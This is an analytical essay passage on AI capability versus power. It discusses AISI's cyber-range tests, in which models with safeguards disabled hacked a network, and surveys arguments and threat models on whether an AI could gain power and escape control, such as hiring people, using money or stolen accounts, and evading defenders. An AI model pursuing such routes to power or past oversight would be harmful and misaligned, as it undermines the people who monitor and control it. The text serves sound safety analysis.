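The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They found routes through the network that its builders had not planned. This is direct evidence that models can devise attacks themselves, and nobody can safely obtain the same kind of evidence for biological weapons.

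Several conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public would first have to get past the safeguards. Setting off alarms had no consequences in the test because nobody was there to respond, but a real security team would have time during a 15-hour attack to notice it and shut the attacker out.

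Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. We learn much less about other networks, because all the runs were on the same one.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
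| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on medium and hard challenges about twice as often as the older model, but it still failed most of the hard challenges and all of the hardest. It succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, where the older model had no successes. A higher success rate at each step could explain this jump, because the improvement compounds over the many steps of a long attack.

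AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. The Zero Energy result supports the claim about new attacks, at least against a network with no active defenders. It is weaker evidence of the ability to find and exploit flaws in many real systems, and Irregular's results suggest that this ability was still limited in GPT-6 Astra.

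The models are also improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### Why a test shows more about hacking than about biology

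A model breaks into simulated and real networks the same way, by sending commands to computers. If it can break into a simulated network, the main remaining questions are whether the real one has similar weaknesses and whether its defenders react in time. But a model that answers a virology question correctly has done only a small part of what a biological weapon would require.

Feedback is also much faster in hacking. A command that fails usually produces an error within seconds, and the model can easily try something else. Computer-checked proofs give models the same advantage in mathematics. In biology, it may take days to find out that an experiment has failed, and the result often doesn't show why.

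A software exploit is also easier to reuse than a laboratory procedure. Once a model has written a program that exploits a flaw, anyone with a copy can use it until someone fixes the flaw. A laboratory procedure has to be carried out successfully each time, and a person who has only the written version may lack the skill to do that.

A cyber range result is therefore a good reason for companies to strengthen their defences straight away. A high virology score is a good reason to run a laboratory trial and prepare safeguards in the meantime, since both take months. This difference between the fields could shrink if more laboratories let customers order experiments by computer, because a model could then do more of the work by sending commands, and an attacker would need less manual skill. The companies running those laboratories would then have to check what customers are trying to make.

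## Separate capability from power

Power here means the ability to change the world as one intends. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) defines it almost the same way, as the ability to modify one's environment. The words "as one intends" exclude accidents. If a model deletes a company's database by mistake, it does a lot of damage, but that doesn't show it could achieve any particular result.

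A very capable system can have little power. If a model designs an excellent bridge, nothing changes unless people read the design, like it, and have the land, steel, money, permits and builders to construct it. A simple system can also have a lot of power. For example, a few lines of code that control a dam's gates can flood a valley.

A capable model may give power to its users without gaining any itself. A company that uses a model to win customers gains power, and so does a criminal who uses one to rob a bank. For an AI to gain power for itself, it would also have to pursue some goal of its own and keep people from stopping it.

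### Cats, emus and castaways

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking may understand the cat perfectly, but he can't make it go in if it refuses. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server would also have no usable body and would have to talk people into things. He then imagines Einstein with the same problem. Einstein could pick the cat up, but he would have to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat could put up a good fight.

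Hawking could still have got his cat to the vet by asking a carer to catch it with food or a towel. Owners also decide where a cat lives and whether it has kittens, so a cat may win some struggles, but its owner controls nearly everything else. Cegłowski adds that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be unable to think like a human, just as we can't think like a cat. That was reasonable in 2016, but it is less convincing for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can ask people questions.

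His next example is the Emu War of 1932, when the Australian army sent only a few soldiers with two machine guns to kill large numbers of emus to help farmers. The birds scattered and mostly escaped. When the authorities later offered a bounty for each bird, they paid for more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. The authorities got more birds killed by paying other people to do the work, not by becoming cleverer.

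Cegłowski's best argument draws on the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which the castaways include a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts but can't build a boat. He says Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island, because that ability belongs to a whole civilisation. He is right that clever people owe most of their power to suppliers, tools and each other. But a model with an internet connection can order from the same suppliers as Intel's designers, if it has money and permission to spend it.

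Capability also achieves nothing without a goal. Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. A very capable model might likewise never try to gain power, but this is only slightly reassuring, because developers build agents to pursue whatever goals their users give them.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, made a more general argument in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he calls intelligence "situational" because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He asks how a human brain would fare in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea.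 He thinks our environment, rather than our brains, currently limits our intelligence. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in the ability to shape the environment, as between chimpanzees and people. A smarter opponent may also use facts that we don't know. For example, someone who doesn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure could study the plans for an air conditioner and not expect it to blow cold air.

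Both sides can appeal to human history. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. People had brains much like ours for at least 100,000 years before they had steel or electricity, so the brain alone was not enough. But it was necessary, since chimpanzees lived on the same planet over the same period and built nothing comparable.

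People took a long time to gain power because they had to build up knowledge and tools from almost nothing. A language model starts with most of what people wrote down, in a world that already has factories and laboratories. The slow growth of human power is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model could gain power. That speed depends more on how freely people let the model use what they have built.

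Chollet has since compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where the gains shrink as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but thinks Chollet is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right that there is a limit, it would apply to how well a mind turns information into skill, not to how fast the mind works or how many copies of it can run.

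### From capability to power to loss of control

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. The fear, as they describe it, is that growing capability will give AI systems more and more power, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capability from leading to power, so they focus on alignment, which means getting powerful systems not to act against human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan instead want to prevent capability from turning into dangerous power.

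Many methods for controlling AI systems come from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. These methods can work even if the model's goals are wrong.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their follow-up, adds that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it. An AI can't remove such a limit by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. A brilliant AI might design a replacement in a day, but the authorities could still take years to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve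 itself repeatedly.

People have to maintain external limits, and companies may be tempted to loosen them because an agent with more access usually gets more done. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this temptation but think that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That is plausible for frequent, visible errors, but less so for a rare disaster that harms mostly outsiders, since a company could profit for years before it happened.

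Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people already perform these tasks about as well as possible. The forecasting prediction is now close to being tested, because the best bots drew level with a team of professionals in 2026. If the prediction is right, the bots should stay roughly level with the professionals on geopolitical questions rather than pull clearly ahead.

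There is less evidence on persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise a set of tests in which people lost little or nothing by being persuaded, for example by giving a £20 bonus to charity. Persuading someone to be generous is much easier than persuading a guard to open a vault.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a better model wouldn't by itself settle the disagreement. Settling it would take evidence about how quickly capability turns into power.

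In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguished AI's effect on jobs from its misuse in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but is much more worried about hacking and biological weapons. AI changes jobs slowly because organisations first have to change their products, routines and rules, while attackers don't have to wait for those changes. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore rely on better defences across society, rather than slow adoption, to limit misuse. But many defenders are slow organisations themselves. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to replace vulnerable software.

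### The returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei expects far more from AI than Kapoor and Narayanan do, but his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) doesn't treat intelligence as unlimited power either. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, he compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much when the planes have run out. He asks what would run out in the same way if intelligence were plentiful, and gives five answers, which padrian2s, in *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, summarises. The examples and remedies in this table are illustrations:

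| Limit | Example | What might ease it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days to grow | Running more experiments at once |
| Missing data | Nobody has tested a drug on a certain protein | New measurements |
| Complexity | Small errors ruin long-range weather forecasts | Better measurements, up to a point |
| Human rules and habits | A new drug needs official approval | Changing the rules, or breaking them |
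| Physical law | No signal travels faster than light | Nothing |

Suppose researchers on a twelve-month project spend six months thinking and six waiting for experiments. If an AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes six months, and a more intelligent AI can't shorten that by thinking even faster.

More generally, if thinking takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

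1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With instant thinking, the result is 2 for f = 50%, 10 for f = 90% and 100 for f = 99%. Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which is a tenfold speed-up. For that to happen, either thinking must take up at least 90% of the time now, or the waiting must shrink too.

Waiting can be shortened in several ways, such as by running fewer experiments. If the six months consist of six one-month experiments, and a better researcher would have needed only two, the project takes two months and is six times as fast.

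Researchers can also run experiments side by side. Suppose a project needs three month-long experiments in a row, and the result of each determines which of four to do next. Running every possible experiment at once takes one month instead of three, but requires 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 experiments instead of 3. Running that many experiments is easy in a computer simulation but expensive in a laboratory.

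The calculation also covers only the speed of a single project. A thousand copies of a model could run a thousand six-month projects at once if they had enough laboratories.

Some delays are hard to avoid. A trial that has to show five-year survival takes five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as tumour size. By contrast, a mathematician or a hacker rarely has to wait for anything except a computer.

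Amodei concludes that AI will keep getting smarter but that other factors will eventually limit its effect. A reply in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong page that quotes him, asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a good reason not to treat today's waiting times as permanent, but a project has to get past all its bottlenecks to become dramatically faster. If an AI eliminates every step except one that takes 5% of the original time, the project becomes only 20 times as fast.

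### Copies, money and hired hands

An AI without a body may be able to use other people's. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his earlier definition of "powerful AI", which begins with a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He also expects that the computers used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the lower speed, a million copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as

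1,000,000 × 10 × 168/40 = 42 million

people who work 40 hours a week.

These copies would be less useful than 42 million different people, because they would tend to share the same blind spots. They would also need a great many computers, and the owners of those computers can switch them off.

There is some evidence that teams of copies can complete large projects. In May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues count this as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. But they object that Google's "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and that Google released neither the code nor a record of the agents' work. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents may have copied parts of one.

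Money can replace a body more directly. A person who never leaves their room can have a house built if they have a telephone and a bank account. Hiring people also avoids having to persuade them to act against their own interests, since a courier who delivers a parcel for a fair wage isn't doing that. The courier doesn't need to know what the parcel is for, or that the customer is a model.

A model would still face obstacles that a rich person doesn't. It can't own property or sign contracts in its own name, so it would need to act through a willing person, a company or a stolen account. Banks check identities, and large or unusual purchases attract attention. A bigger plan also gives more people a chance to notice it and refuse to help.

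Cegłowski's talk lists six skills that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks an AI would need to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A model could practise all of them through a computer, but the evidence that models have these skills is uneven. Models have broken into a hardened test network and proved famous theorems, and the best one completes about two in five freelance projects to a professional standard. The tests covered so far show little about whether a model could manipulate many people or carry out a long plan while others tried to stop it.

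Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, objects to comparing a conflict with AI to a chess game between people and a superior AI, because in a real conflict people could use every tool they have, including other AI systems. The relevant comparison is therefore between an AI and people with AI. This is reassuring only if the defenders' systems are about as good, already in place and free of the attacker's faults. If both sides use copies of the same model, the defenders can't assume their systems are free of those faults.

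### Robots and revenue

A language model might also control a body directly. Suppose a general-purpose model could make a simulated humanoid robot complete 60% of its assigned tasks.

This would show that the model could turn what it knows into movement, at least in simulation, so the lack of a body might not be a permanent barrier. It wouldn't show that the model could do the same with a real robot, which can break, slip or run out of power. A success rate of 60% would also be low for a job with several stages, because errors compound.

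A model that could control robots perfectly would still have little power if it had no robots to control. People decide how many robots to build, where to put them and which software may operate them. Success in a simulation would therefore be evidence of capability, but it would be evidence of power only where people had already connected models to machines.

Money would be more direct evidence of power. Suppose that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earned far more than forecasters had expected.

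AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's view that advanced AI will spread slowly. In a guide published after that reply, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that access to AI is a poor measure of its use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, most used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

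Revenue is better evidence than sign-ups, because customers usually stop paying for things they don't find useful. Unexpectedly high revenue would suggest that many customers had found AI useful sooner than forecasters expected. But companies can pay for AI without changing how they work, and a few heavy users can account for much of the spending. Even $100 billion in annual revenue would be less than a thousandth of the world's economic output.

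The money would also give the companies the power to buy computers, hire people and influence governments. Their models would share that power only to the extent that people followed the models' advice or let them spend the money.
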